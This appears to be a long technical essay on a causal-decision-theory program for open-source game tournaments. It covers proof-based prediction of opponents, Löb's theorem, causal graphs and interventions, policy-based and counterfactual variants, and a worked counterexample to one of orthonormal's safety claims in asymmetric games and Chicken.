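orthonormal expects both searches to fail, apart from a possible case in which FairBot succeeds at the last moment. FairBot then defects and gets 3, and AntiFairBot cooperates and gets 0. It takes a more powerful module than theirs to deduce this.

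FairBot will find no proof that a constant defector cooperates, but a proof module of the same kind cannot prove even this. It would have to prove that it never proves a falsehood, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Opponents that act when a proof search fails are therefore a common source of "unknown".

How much X loses when it cannot analyse its opponent depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it loses nothing, because its best reply is to defect whatever the opponent does. In the Battle of the Sexes it can end up with nothing. Suppose X is the player who gets 2 when both choose *a* and 1 when both choose *b*, and that its default is *a*. If an opponent that it cannot analyse chooses *b*, X gets 0. If X had been able to deduce *b*, it would have switched to *b* and got 1. *Decision Theories* recommends this kind of adjustment in coordination games, although a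 variant that insists on its equilibrium payoff would not make it.

### Opponents that choose at random

So far, Y has made a definite move, which X tries to deduce. But the rules also allow Y to use random numbers, in which case its code may determine only the probability of each move. X may then be able to deduce those probabilities, but not the move itself.

X can't ask about every possible mixture in turn, because there are infinitely many. It can instead have the module search, up to some limit, for a proof of any statement of the form "Y outputs y₁ with probability q₁, y₂ with probability q₂, and so on". If it finds one, it gives each of its own actions the score

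EU(x) = q₁ · U(x, y₁) + q₂ · U(x, y₂) + … + qₘ · U(x, yₘ)

and outputs the action with the highest score. A deduced definite move is the special case in which one of the probabilities is 1.

Take a program that throws Rock half the time, and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. X calculates:

- Rock: ½ · 0 + ¼ · (−1) + ¼ · 1 = 0
- Paper: ½ · 1 + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · (−1) = ¼
- Scissors: ½ · (−1) + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 0 = −¼

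It throws Paper every time and wins a quarter of a point per round on average.

The best reply to a mixture can differ from the best reply to its most likely move. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose Y chooses *a* with probability 0.4 and *b* with probability 0.6. Choosing *b* would give X 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average, while choosing *a* would give it 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so X chooses *a*. It would switch to *b* only if the probability of *a* fell below one third.

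If Y throws Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each, all of X's actions score 0 on average, and the rule for ties makes X throw Rock every time. This does no harm here, though it would normally make X easy to beat, because X has proved that Y will still mix evenly even though Y can read X's code.

### Why X doesn't just check whether the two outputs match

The CDT program defects against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each copy gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated. One possible fix is to add a rule that X follows before doing anything else. X tries to prove "X and Y output the same move", and if it succeeds, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the CDT program as before.

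The rule works against a copy, since two copies of a program with the same inputs produce the same output. It is also safe against a constant defector. If X found a proof that their outputs match, it would cooperate and the outputs would differ, making the proven statement false. A sound module cannot prove a false statement, so X finds no such proof and defects.

orthonormal warns that this program may well cooperate with a constant cooperator. Let S be "X and Y output the same move", where Y always cooperates:

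1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then X finds the proof and cooperates.
3. Y cooperates whatever happens.
4. The outputs match, so S is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

If X searches far enough to find the proof, it cooperates and gets 2 points, while the CDT program gets 3 against Y. Y would have cooperated anyway, so the match was in effect a one-player game, and nothing about Y gave X a reason to cooperate.

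Since Y always cooperates, S ("X and Y output the same move") amounts to "X cooperates". X therefore searches for a proof that it will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. In *AI cooperation in practice*, cousin_it examines a program with the same structure. The program searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if all three searches fail it returns 0. cousin_it argues that the program returns 1. No payoffs are involved, and 1 has an advantage only because the program looks for it first. If it looked for 2 first, the same argument would imply that it returns 2.

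Putting the new rule at the end does not make it work. Suppose X first tries to deduce Y's move. If it succeeds, it plays the best reply, and if it fails, it checks whether the outputs match. X now defects against the constant cooperator, as it should. But suppose X plays a copy of itself, and let S be the statement "the copy defects". If S is provable, X finds the proof and defects, since that is the best reply. The copy runs the same code, so it defects too, and S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so X defects against its copy and never reaches the rule that was supposed to make them cooperate.

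## What makes the program causal, and the dispute over its model of the world

The CDT program edits the game's code, proves what the opponent does, and looks for the largest number in a column. It contains no instruction about causes, but orthonormal called it an instance of causal decision theory because it treats its own output as unable to affect the opponent's. Causal graphs, which many causal decision theorists use to calculate an action's effects, show where in the program this happens.

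### Interventions in a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. The model gives each variable a probability distribution that depends only on the values of its parents, written paᵢ for the i-th variable. The probability of a complete set of values is then a product:

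P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a way to calculate what an action would bring about in such a graph. To set the variable Xⱼ to the value xⱼ, one cuts the arrows into Xⱼ, fixes its value, and recomputes everything downstream. Pearl writes this intervention as "do". It removes one factor from the product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = xⱼ)) = ∏ᵢ≠ⱼ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

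Any combination in which Xⱼ has a different value gets a probability of 0. Causal decision theory then scores an act *a* by adding up the utilities of the possible outcomes *o*:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

Arbital's *Causal decision theories*, an online reference article, gives the example of a parasite that makes people enjoy petting cats. Of the people who pet a certain kitten, 20% have the parasite, compared with 10% of those who don't. The kitten doesn't carry it. Suppose half of all people pet the kitten, so 15% of people have the parasite overall. The probability of having the parasite is 20% given that one pets the kitten, but 15% given either do(pet) or do(don't pet), because the parasite influences petting and the intervention removes that influence. The causal theorist therefore pets the kitten, while the evidential theorist may refuse because petting is evidence of having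 the parasite.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper had written the theory without graphs, using counterfactual conditionals. If A □→ O means "if A were done, O would result", their formula is

EU(A) = Σₒ P(A □→ O) · U(O)

This "if" differs from the one in a conditional probability. Arbital compares "If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot John F. Kennedy, somebody else did" with "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have." The first is almost certainly true, since Kennedy was shot, but anyone who believes Oswald acted alone will reject the second.

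It also differs from the "if" of formal logic, which misled the naive program. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* quotes an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about a piece of butter that was eaten yesterday and never heated. In formal logic, "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true, because nobody heated it. Pearl's method gives only one answer, because the graph specifies how melting depends on heat.

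### Replacing a program with a constant function

In the essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares applies the same method to a graph in which the action node is itself a program. A fortune teller can reliably read people's destinies from their palms, and the agent is considering surgery to give itself a better palm. The graph has four nodes:

- **Surgery** is the agent's program, which outputs yes or no.
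- **Destiny** is good or bad, with even odds.
- **Fortune**, the fortune teller's reading, is good if the agent has surgery, and otherwise matches Destiny.
- **Payoff** is $100 for a good destiny and $10 for a bad one, minus $10 for surgery.

The agent evaluates "yes" by replacing the program at the Surgery node with a function that returns yes for every input. It evaluates "no" the same way, with a function that always returns no.

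| | Good destiny | Bad destiny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgery** | $90 | $0 | $45 |
| **No surgery** | $100 | $10 | $55 |

Most people with good readings do well, and surgery would guarantee a good reading. The agent still refuses it because changing the reading doesn't change the destiny.

The CDT program does the same when it replaces the call to X with "x = D". In both cases, a fixed answer replaces a program that would have calculated one, and the rest of the model stays the same.

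Soares regards this as the source of the theory's trouble with copies. In his "mirror token trade", a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in hundreds of dollars, the agent plays against a copy of itself. The agent replaces its own decision with a constant function but leaves the copy's decision alone. Keeping the token then looks $100 better than giving it away, however likely the copy is to give. Both keep their tokens, and each gets $100 instead of the $200 they would each get if both gave. The calculation includes cases in which the two decisions differ, which can't happen if both players run the same program and ignore which player they are.

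### What the CDT program holds fixed

A match between X and Y has this causal structure:

```
code of X  -->  output of X  -->  payoff
code of X  -->  output of Y  -->  payoff
code of Y  -->  output of Y
```

The diagram omits the game's code because it stays the same throughout. An arrow runs from X's code to Y's output because Y reads that code before moving, but there is no arrow from X's output to Y's output.

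Let y\* be the move that X deduces for Y:

y\* = Y(code of G, other role, code of X)

X then outputs the *x* that maximises U(x, y\*). This step makes the program causal, because the formula for y\* contains X's real code, which stays the same while X tries out different values of *x*. In the graph, X cuts the arrow from its code to its own output but keeps the arrow from its code to Y's output. As orthonormal explains, X takes into account what Y infers about it, but only as if Y were analysing an unrelated program.

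Substitution alone does not make a program causal. X replaces both outputs to fill in the payoff matrix, and a program based on another theory could do the same. The theories differ in the next step, where a program based on timeless decision theory, a rival of causal decision theory, also changes the code that Y receives.

The CDT program can do better than a simple application of Pearl's formula because it deduces y\* from its own code and doesn't rely on a general estimate of what opponents do. Arbital describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which winnings are taxed at 50% unless the agent pays a $900 fee. The agent chooses both how many boxes to take and whether to pay:

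| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Both boxes, no fee** | $500,500 | $500 |
| **Opaque box only, no fee** | $500,000 | $0 |
| **Both boxes, fee** | $1,000,100 | $100 |
| **Opaque box only, fee** | $999,100 | −$900 |

Suppose two thirds of people take one box. A causal agent that hasn't yet considered its own inclination may give the opaque box a two-thirds chance of being full. It then expects about $666,767 from taking both boxes and paying the fee, and $333,833 from taking both without paying. The agent pays, but the predictor foresaw that it would take both boxes, so the agent gets $100 when it could have had $500.

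If the CDT program deduces that the predictor left the box empty, it reads the right-hand column, takes both boxes without paying the fee, and gets $500. If the deduction fails, its default leads to the same choice. Taking both boxes is always better than taking one, whether or not the agent pays the fee, so in equilibrium the predictor expects two boxes and paying the fee wastes money. Arbital suggests repairing the ordinary theory by letting the agent observe its first impulse, update its beliefs, and recalculate until its choice is stable. The program doesn't need this repair, but it still gets far less than the $999,100 that a predictable one-boxer would get by paying the fee.

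The default fits causal decision theory less well than any other part of the program. Pearl's formula requires a probability for each of Y's moves, but when the module returns "unknown", X plays an equilibrium strategy instead of estimating those probabilities. That strategy comes from game theory, not from the expected-utility formula.

### Would a more accurate graph be enough?

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that an action may lead an agent to see itself as a certain type of person, which affects how it thinks others see it and how it sees people similar to it. Some readers of orthonormal's series argued that a good causal graph would already include these connections. In their view, causal decision theory with a sufficiently accurate graph is the same as timeless decision theory and would cooperate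 with a copy of itself.

The most detailed argument came from a commenter who suggested putting whole programs in the payoff table in place of moves. With Howard's MIRROR, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma is:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
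| **MIRROR** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are two equilibria here in which both players choose the same program. Each player gets 1 if both choose the program that always defects, and 2 if both choose MIRROR. An agent that compares the equilibria can see that the MIRROR equilibrium is better.

orthonormal was persuaded at first, and wrote that a clever causal agent could act like a timeless one by choosing which program to output instead of which move. Later orthonormal withdrew this. If X treats its output as separate from the rest of the graph, then Y's move is already settled when X chooses, and defecting pays more whatever that move is. X would still choose to defect always.

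The commenter was not convinced, and asked how X's output could be treated as separate when the opponent has X's source code. On this view, the real decision is what to write in the code. The commenter's diagram had three decision nodes, for the code of X, of Y and of the game, each belonging to a different agent. Arrows led from these to both outputs, so changing X's code could change what Y does. orthonormal answered that causal decision theory, as its defenders define it, accounts for agents who see the effects of an action but not for agents who predict the action.

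A programmer deciding what to submit can affect both outputs, because the opponent will read the submission. If the other programmer has submitted MIRROR, then submitting MIRROR causes a payoff of 2 and submitting a constant defector causes a payoff of 1, so a causal decision theorist can choose MIRROR without changing the theory. The CDT program, however, chooses during the match, when Y already has its code. A causal programmer may therefore have good reason to submit something other than the CDT program, but this doesn't make the CDT program cooperate.

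Nor does the accuracy of the graph settle what an agent will do. *Decision theory* describes three kinds of agent that use Pearl's method but intervene in different places:

| Where the agent intervenes | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its "innards", the physical circuitry that produces the action | Takes one box | Cooperates only if having cooperative innards physically causes the other to cooperate |
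| The output of the algorithm that it runs | Takes one box | Cooperates if the other is likely enough to be running the same algorithm |

The agent that intervenes on its action is a causal decision theorist. Its graph would be more accurate if it included the agent's innards as a common cause of the action and the prediction, but the agent would still take both boxes, because intervening on the action cuts the arrow from the innards to the action. In the comments, one reader asked whether the three agents use the same graph. The reply was that their graphs differ, but the agents need to differ only in the node where each intervenes.

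The readers could reply that a single node should stand for X's output and every copy or prediction of it. In a match between two copies, substituting an action at this node would change both calls in the game's code. Cooperating would give 2 and defecting 1, so X would cooperate. But an arrow in a causal graph normally stands for a physical influence, and neither copy's output influences the other's. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory, makes the same distinction. It describes causal decision theory as counting only physical causation, while functional decision theory uses a different notion of dependence, under which the outputs of two identical algorithms depend on each other.

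The commenter also argued that ignoring predictions comes from the physics most causal theorists believe in, not from their decision rule. Someone who thought that perfect prediction required information to travel backwards in time would have a causal reason to take one box. That is correct, but it doesn't help in the tournament. X has the information that Y received X's code before either program moved, so Y can predict X without anything travelling backwards in time.

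### Where would the graph come from?

orthonormal also asked how a program could generate the right graph automatically from the source code of a game and an opponent. The commenter imagined building it from the game's code, with the opponent's code as one of the nodes. Working out what arbitrary code does can be arbitrarily difficult, but the commenter regarded this as a problem for computer science and not for decision theory, and said that a good theory should find easy problems easy and hard problems hard. orthonormal replied that a method that handled a wide range of games, even if not all of them, would be fascinating. The commenter did not supply one.

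An exact copy is the easiest case, but even then the two programs get different inputs, because one is told that it is player 1 and the other that it is player 2. X would have to prove that this makes no difference before merging their outputs into one node. Soares deals with the same problem by stipulating that the program in his mirror token trade is colour-blind, so it cannot tell the red player from the green one.

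The connection is harder to detect if Y is a copy of X with a few extra spaces, because their texts no longer match exactly. A predictor may also contain no copy of X and make its forecast by proving something about X's code. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output.

The method must also not connect things that are merely correlated. One reader of *Decision theory* imagined a predictor that only checks whether a person has a red or a blue dot on their forehead. Everyone with a red dot has a mental dysfunction that makes them take one box, while everyone with a blue dot has a working brain and has always taken both. The predictor has always been right, but someone with a blue dot should still take both boxes, because a different decision wouldn't change the dot.

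The CDT program only has to find the line of the game's code that calls X, so it doesn't need to recognise copies or predictions of itself. One reader objected that orthonormal's version of timeless decision theory needs someone to divide the world into the agent, other agents and everything else before it can start. The CDT program depends on the same division, which the tournament supplies. Without it, the program would have to work out which events count as its own action, and it has no procedure for doing so.

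So orthonormal's question is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that a better graph solves the problem, although it does not show that such a graph is impossible. Until someone explains how a program would find that graph, the claim is only a description of what it should contain.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a version of the theory that keeps ordinary causal arrows but intervenes earlier in the graph. Policy-based causal decision theory adds a node for the agent's policy, meaning the rule that tells it what to do in each decision problem. The policy causes the act, and it can also cause a prediction of the act. If π(a) is the policy of being the kind of agent that does *a* in the present problem, the agent chooses the *a* with the highest value of

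EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(policy = π(a))) · U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, ordinary causal decision theory and the policy-based theory can use the same graph. An agent that intervenes on its act takes both boxes. If it intervenes on its policy instead, it also changes the prediction, so with a perfect predictor it compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,000 for both, and takes one box. The policy-based agent would still pet the kitten, because its policy doesn't cause the parasite.

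Functional decision theory intervenes on the output of an algorithm. Barnett intervenes on the policy instead, because of the problem that made the naive program fail. Supposing that an algorithm gives an output other than its real one is a contradiction, and any payoff follows from a contradiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed functional decision theory, call this problem technical rather than philosophical, since people manage to reason about such cases. Barnett thinks it is better to ask what would happen if the agent had a different procedure, which is false but not contradictory.

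One objection is that a policy-based agent might act as if it had made good choices in the past when it had not. Barnett tests this with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. People who preregistered last year get a $100 discount, but the agent can't remember whether it did. If *p* is the probability that it preregistered, joining is worth

50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50

dollars, so the agent should join only if *p* is at least one half. But the best overall policy is to preregister and then join, and an agent that follows it would join however small *p* is. Barnett avoids this by treating policies as different only if they disagree about the present decision, which makes the policy-based answer the same as the causal one. Barnett admits that this may look ad hoc, and replies that an agent that is really uncertain about its past act can't also treat that act as part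 of the policy it is choosing. This is reasonable for the gym, but it means that someone must decide how finely to divide policies before the theory gives an answer.

In the tournament, the natural equivalent of a policy is the program's code. Changing X's code changes what Y reads, so the policy-based theory can favour cooperation when Y's move depends on that code. It is not enough for Y to be a copy of X, because if X's code had been different, Y's code would have stayed the same unless something physically linked the two. Barnett interprets the psychological twin problem to mean that the twin uses the same decision function as the agent, whatever that function is. A tournament in which programmers submit their programs separately does not guarantee this.

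### Is the theory about causes or counterfactuals?

Philosophers also disagree about whether causation belongs in the theory. Hedden (2022), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that an act should be judged by what would happen if one performed it, not by what the act would cause, and that the resulting theory differs from causal decision theory and improves on it. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the founders of causal decision theory already held the view Hedden recommends. Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all used counterfactuals explicitly, and Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version of his theory. According to Gallow, their theories differ mainly in how much they assume is settled about what would happen.

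Gallow illustrates this with someone who can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "if I bet, I would lose $99" and "if I bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives both a probability of 0, so the bet is worth 0 and seems acceptable. Lewis avoids this result by using facts about what the chances would be. The CDT program does much the same when its opponent uses random numbers, weighting its payoffs by the probabilities it has deduced. When the opponent's move is definite, each substitution gives a single payoff, and the founders' formulas agree.

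On Hedden's distinction, the program is counterfactual. One of his examples is overdetermination, where an act causes a good outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose Y outputs *a* in a game that pays X $1 if at least one player outputs *a*, plus 10 cents if X outputs *b*. If X also outputs *a*, its output is arguably one of the causes of the dollar, whereas *b* causes only the 10 cents. By substitution, the program computes $1.00 for *a* and $1.10 for *b* without determining which output caused the dollar, so it outputs *b*, which is clearly right.

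Hedden's case of determinism is closer to the dispute about copies. If X's code makes it defect, X could have cooperated only if its code had been different or if a program could output something other than what its code determines. Substitution corresponds to the second option, because it overrides X's code at one line and leaves everything earlier unchanged, including the code that Y receives. If X's code had been different, Y might have moved differently too.

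Counterfactuals alone don't determine which option to take. In an example from Gallow (2022), *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, a friend tells a person standing somewhere high up that they would die if they jumped. The person answers, "If I were to jump, there would be a safety net." The friend holds fixed that there is no net, and the person holds fixed that they have no death wish. A program that reasoned like the person would conclude that if it cooperated, its copy would cooperate too. Causal decision theory has to rule this out, and Skyrms and the followers of Pearl do so by stipulating that everything except the choice and its effects stays the same. The theory therefore still needs causation to determine what to hold fixed.

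## What can be proved about its play

Results about the CDT program's play are fairly easy to prove because the program holds its opponent's move fixed. orthonormal stated four, of which all but the last are correct: the program does as well as possible against opponents that ignore its code, it gets at least its equilibrium payoff in zero-sum games, it always picks a dominant action when it has one, and no opponent can profit by pushing it below its worst equilibrium payoff. The proofs assume that the inference module never errs and that the program has the right payoff matrix.

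### Three results that hold

Suppose Y's output, *y*, doesn't depend on X's code, and the module can deduce *y*. Any program that met Y would face the same move, so none could get more than the largest entry in the *y* column of the matrix. X outputs the action that earns this entry, so no program does better against Y. The same argument works with expected payoffs if Y plays a fixed mixture that the module can deduce.

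Both conditions matter. If Y's throw in Rock, Paper, Scissors depends on a calculation too long for the module, X falls back on its default and misses a win. If Y reads X's code, X still makes the best reply to Y's move, but a different program might have faced a better move. Against MIRROR, for example, a copy of MIRROR earns 2 points and X earns only 1.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a value. The row player's equilibrium strategy earns at least this value on average whatever the column player does, and the column player's equilibrium strategy stops the row player from averaging more. The value of Rock, Paper, Scissors is 0. X always averages at least the value:

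1. If the module returns "unknown", X plays its equilibrium strategy, which earns at least the value against anything.
2. If the module deduces Y's move or mixture, X plays the best reply to it. The best reply earns at least as much as the equilibrium strategy would have, so it also earns at least the value.

Access to X's default gives Y no advantage, but the two programs need separate random numbers. If Y had access to X's draws, it would play Paper whenever X played Rock.

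In other games, the default guarantees much less. In the Battle of the Sexes, X can end up with nothing if it can't analyse its opponent. A player who prefers *a* could average two thirds of a point against any opponent by choosing *a* one third of the time and *b* otherwise.

If X has a dominant action *d*, it outputs *d* whether or not it succeeds in deducing Y's move. This is because *d* is the best reply to any move X might deduce, and it is also X's part of every equilibrium, since a player doing anything else would gain by switching to *d*. X would output *d* even if the module were wrong about Y.

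This is why X always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though the result doesn't guarantee a good payoff.

### A counterexample to the fourth result

orthonormal's remaining claim compares X's payoff with its worst equilibrium. Take the Nash equilibrium that pays X least, and let u₀ and v₀ be what it pays X and Y. The claim is that in every match

U(X, Y) ≥ u₀ or V(X, Y) ≤ v₀

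An opponent Y might be able to push X's payoff below u₀, but not while getting more than v₀ itself. orthonormal concludes that if Y tries to maximise its own payoff, X should get at least the value of its worst equilibrium.

orthonormal gave no proof, and the discussion under the post turned to other subjects, including random numbers, self-sacrifice and climate treaties. The following counterexample is new, and small enough to check by hand. X picks the row and gets the first payoff.

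| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

L is Y's dominant action, since it gives Y 2 instead of 1 against A, and 4 instead of 3 against B. X's best reply to L is A. The only equilibrium is therefore A and L, where both players get 2, and X's default is A.

Now let Y be a program that always outputs R. The module deduces this, so X compares a payoff of 0 for A with 1 for B. X outputs B and gets 1, while Y gets 3. X gets less than its equilibrium payoff and Y gets more than its own, so both halves of the claim are false.

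A self-interested programmer should submit "always R" against X, even though R is a dominated action. Some strange opponents, such as a program that rewards X only if X is provably a causal decision theorist, are set aside by orthonormal on the ground that they aren't really designed to maximise their own payoffs. That reason doesn't apply to "always R", which doesn't look at X's code. The table below gives the payoffs when X's programmer submits either the CDT program or a program that always outputs A, and the rival submits one of two constant programs.

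| | Rival submits "always L" | Rival submits "always R" |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT program** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **"Always A"** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |

Against each of these rivals, the CDT program does at least as well as "always A". But a rival who expects the CDT program will submit "always R", so X gets 1. If X submits "always A" and the rival expects it, the rival will submit "always L" and X gets 2. X therefore gets one point less when its program can predict the opponent.

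The rival doesn't need to know in advance which program its own will face. It can submit a program that outputs R if the opponent's text is exactly X's, and L otherwise. Comparing the texts is simple, so the module can deduce that this program will output R against X.

orthonormal stated a version of the criterion in the comments on *Decision Theories, Part 3.5*. The opponent should not be able to do better than a certain equilibrium unless the agent does better too. A reader answered that a program that always defects already meets this requirement, which is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma because no opponent gets more than 1 from a constant defector. orthonormal replied that the program also had to cooperate with FairBot and with itself.

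The exchange was about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the claim is also true of the CDT program, so the error went unnoticed. The claim is true in every game where X has a dominant action *d*, because X always outputs *d* and Y can do no better than play its equilibrium move, which is a best reply to *d*. It is also true in every zero-sum game, because X never gets less than the value of the game. The counterexample therefore has to come from a game in which X's best action depends on what Y does and the players' interests are partly shared.

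### Moving second

When the deduction fails, X stays at its default. Y then gets at most its payoff in the default equilibrium, because a player can't gain by leaving an equilibrium while the other player stays. This proves part of what orthonormal wanted.

When the deduction succeeds, X changes its action. In the counterexample, Y would lose a point by switching to R if X continued to play A, but X switches to B, which gives Y two more points than A does. The result is the same as if Y had moved first and X had observed the move, although neither program receives the other's output before choosing.

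Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm chooses its output before its rival does. The firm that commits itself first is the leader, and the other is the follower. If b(y) is X's best reply to y, a rival who submits the constant program "always y" gets V(b(y), y), and the best constant program earns

max over y of V(b(y), y)

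Suppose a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, and X's equilibrium action is its only best reply to Y's. Then Y, the leader, gets at least its payoff in that equilibrium. If Y submits its equilibrium action, X will reply with its own, so Y has a reason to submit something else only if that gives it a higher payoff. The best reply must be unique because X breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, which may be worse for Y.

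The follower has no such guarantee. In the counterexample, X loses a point by following. In the Battle of the Sexes, X gets 1 against a rival that always chooses *b*, instead of the 2 it would prefer. That is still better than the two thirds of a point that each player averages in the game's mixed equilibrium, because having a leader prevents the players from choosing different actions.

A leader can sometimes do better by committing to randomize its output. In the counterexample, suppose that Y outputs L with probability *q* and R otherwise, and that X can deduce *q*. X averages 2*q* from A and gets 1 from B, so it outputs B whenever *q* is less than one half. Y then averages 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + *q*. When *q* is 0.49, Y averages 3.49 and X gets 1.

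No opponent Y can get more against X than the larger of two payoffs: the best leader's payoff and Y's payoff in the default equilibrium. If X deduces Y's move or mixture, Y gets what a constant program with the same output would get. If X doesn't, Y gets at most its payoff in the default equilibrium. A more elaborate program can't exceed this limit by making threats or promises, because X responds only to the move that Y actually makes.

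X needs a proof before it departs from its default, and that proof ensures that X is right about Y's move. Y may still have picked the move based on how X would reply.

### Chicken

Chicken is the best-known game in which moving first is an advantage. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight.

| | Y swerves | Y drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **X swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
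| **X drives straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action is dominant, because a driver does better to choose the opposite of what they expect the other to do. If the other goes straight, for example, swerving gets 1 and going straight gets 0.

Against a program that always drives straight, X deduces the move, swerves and gets 1, while the other program gets 3. Against a program that always swerves, X drives straight and gets 3, while the other program gets 1. A rival that can read X's code, or just expects to meet X, should therefore drive straight.

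orthonormal's claim is not false here. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a mixed one in which each driver swerves half the time and averages 1.5. X's worst equilibrium payoff is 1, and that is what it gets. The match shows how weak the claim would be even if it were true, because a rival that plays as aggressively as possible leaves X with exactly the minimum.

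The comparison gives a different result if one uses the default equilibrium, as orthonormal did in a later instalment about another program. Suppose X's programmer chooses driving straight as the default, hoping for a payoff of 3. A program that always drives straight then lowers X's payoff from 3 to 1 and raises its own from 1 to 3. By this standard the CDT program fails in Chicken too, unless its programmer has already chosen the worse equilibrium as the default.

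A commenter on orthonormal's series argued that cooperation between programs is less surprising than it looks, because submitting a program amounts to a binding commitment when everyone knows that the submitted code will run. Game theorists have long known that binding commitments change a game's outcome. The same point explains the stubborn driver, since a constant program is about the simplest commitment there is and X has no way to ignore it.

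Stubbornness is also risky, because two constant programs that both drive straight will crash and get 0 each. In another LessWrong discussion, about agents that choose how they appear to other agents, a commenter called first-mover positions "a limited resource". In a tournament with many stubborn drivers, X swerves and earns 1 point against each of them, while they get 0 against one another.

### A variant that insists on its default payoff

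orthonormal mentions a variant of the CDT program that is harder to push around. It makes its best reply to the deduced move only if this pays more than its default equilibrium. Otherwise it plays the default. orthonormal describes this as insisting on "a good result or else no deal".

In the counterexample, X gets 2 in the default equilibrium. X's best reply to "always R" gets only 1, so the variant outputs A, which gives X 0 and Y 1. A rival who foresees this will submit "always L" instead, and both players will get 2. The rival can't do better by mixing. No mixture lets X get more than 2, so the variant always outputs A, and Y averages at most 2.

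This works in every game, provided that the comparison is with the default equilibrium. There are only two cases:

1. The variant makes its best reply. It does this only if the best reply pays more than the default equilibrium, so nobody has pushed it below that payoff.
2. The variant plays its default. Y's equilibrium move is a best reply to the default, so Y gets no more than its equilibrium payoff.

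So orthonormal's safety claim, restated for the default equilibrium, holds for the variant in the footnote but not for the main program. The main program's guarantees for zero-sum games and dominant actions also hold for the variant, and the proofs are nearly the same.

The variant loses the guarantee against opponents that ignore its code. "Always R" plays R regardless, so the variant loses a point by not playing B. orthonormal makes the same observation about a game like the Battle of the Sexes. The variant's default yields 2, so it rejects an outcome worth 1 and gets 0 against an opponent that always picks the other column.

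Which program does better depends on how many opponents respond to its code. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the opponents in the counterexample are rigid, outputting R whatever happens, and that the rest read X's code and choose the constant move that gives them the highest score. The CDT program gets 1 against every opponent. The variant gets 0 against the rigid opponents and 2 against the others, an average of 2(1 − *r*), so it does better if fewer than half of the opponents are rigid. In Chicken, with driving straight as the default, the variant averages 3(1 − *r*) against the CDT program's 1, so it does better if fewer than two thirds are rigid. orthonormal thought that other algorithms could often get the benefits of both programs.

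The rule could be a little less strict and still ensure that X never falls below its equilibrium payoff while Y gains. Suppose that matching on *a* pays both players 1, matching on *b* pays X 1 and Y 2, and failing to match pays both 0. X uses the variant with *a* as its default, and Y always outputs *b*. X's best reply is *b*, which pays it 1. That isn't more than it gets in the default equilibrium, so the variant outputs *a* and both players get 0. If the variant gave its best reply whenever that paid *at least* as much as the default equilibrium, X would output *b* and get 1.

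orthonormal presents the insisting program as a version of causal decision theory, but it departs from the theory in exactly the matches where it insists. Once X has proved that Y outputs R, the causal formula gives A an expected payoff of 0 and B an expected payoff of 1. Nothing that X does in the match can change Y's move, and the variant still chooses A. The benefit comes from other matches, in which rivals see this behaviour in the code and choose L.

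The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a human case with the same structure. Stormy can blackmail Donald. If she does, he can pay her or expose her, which is worse for him. Stormy knows that he does better to pay, so blackmail is in her interest. If she knew that he was irrational and would expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Schwarz concludes that Donald would be better off if people knew him to be irrational. The CDT program corresponds to the Donald who pays, and the insisting variant corresponds to the Donald who would expose her.

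### Two meanings of "unexploitable"

Writers on program games use "unexploitable" in two senses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it often means that a program never cooperates while its opponent defects. LaVictoire (2014) describes early attempts to find a program that meets this condition and also cooperates with itself. MIRROR does both, because it cooperates only with its own copies, and they cooperate too.

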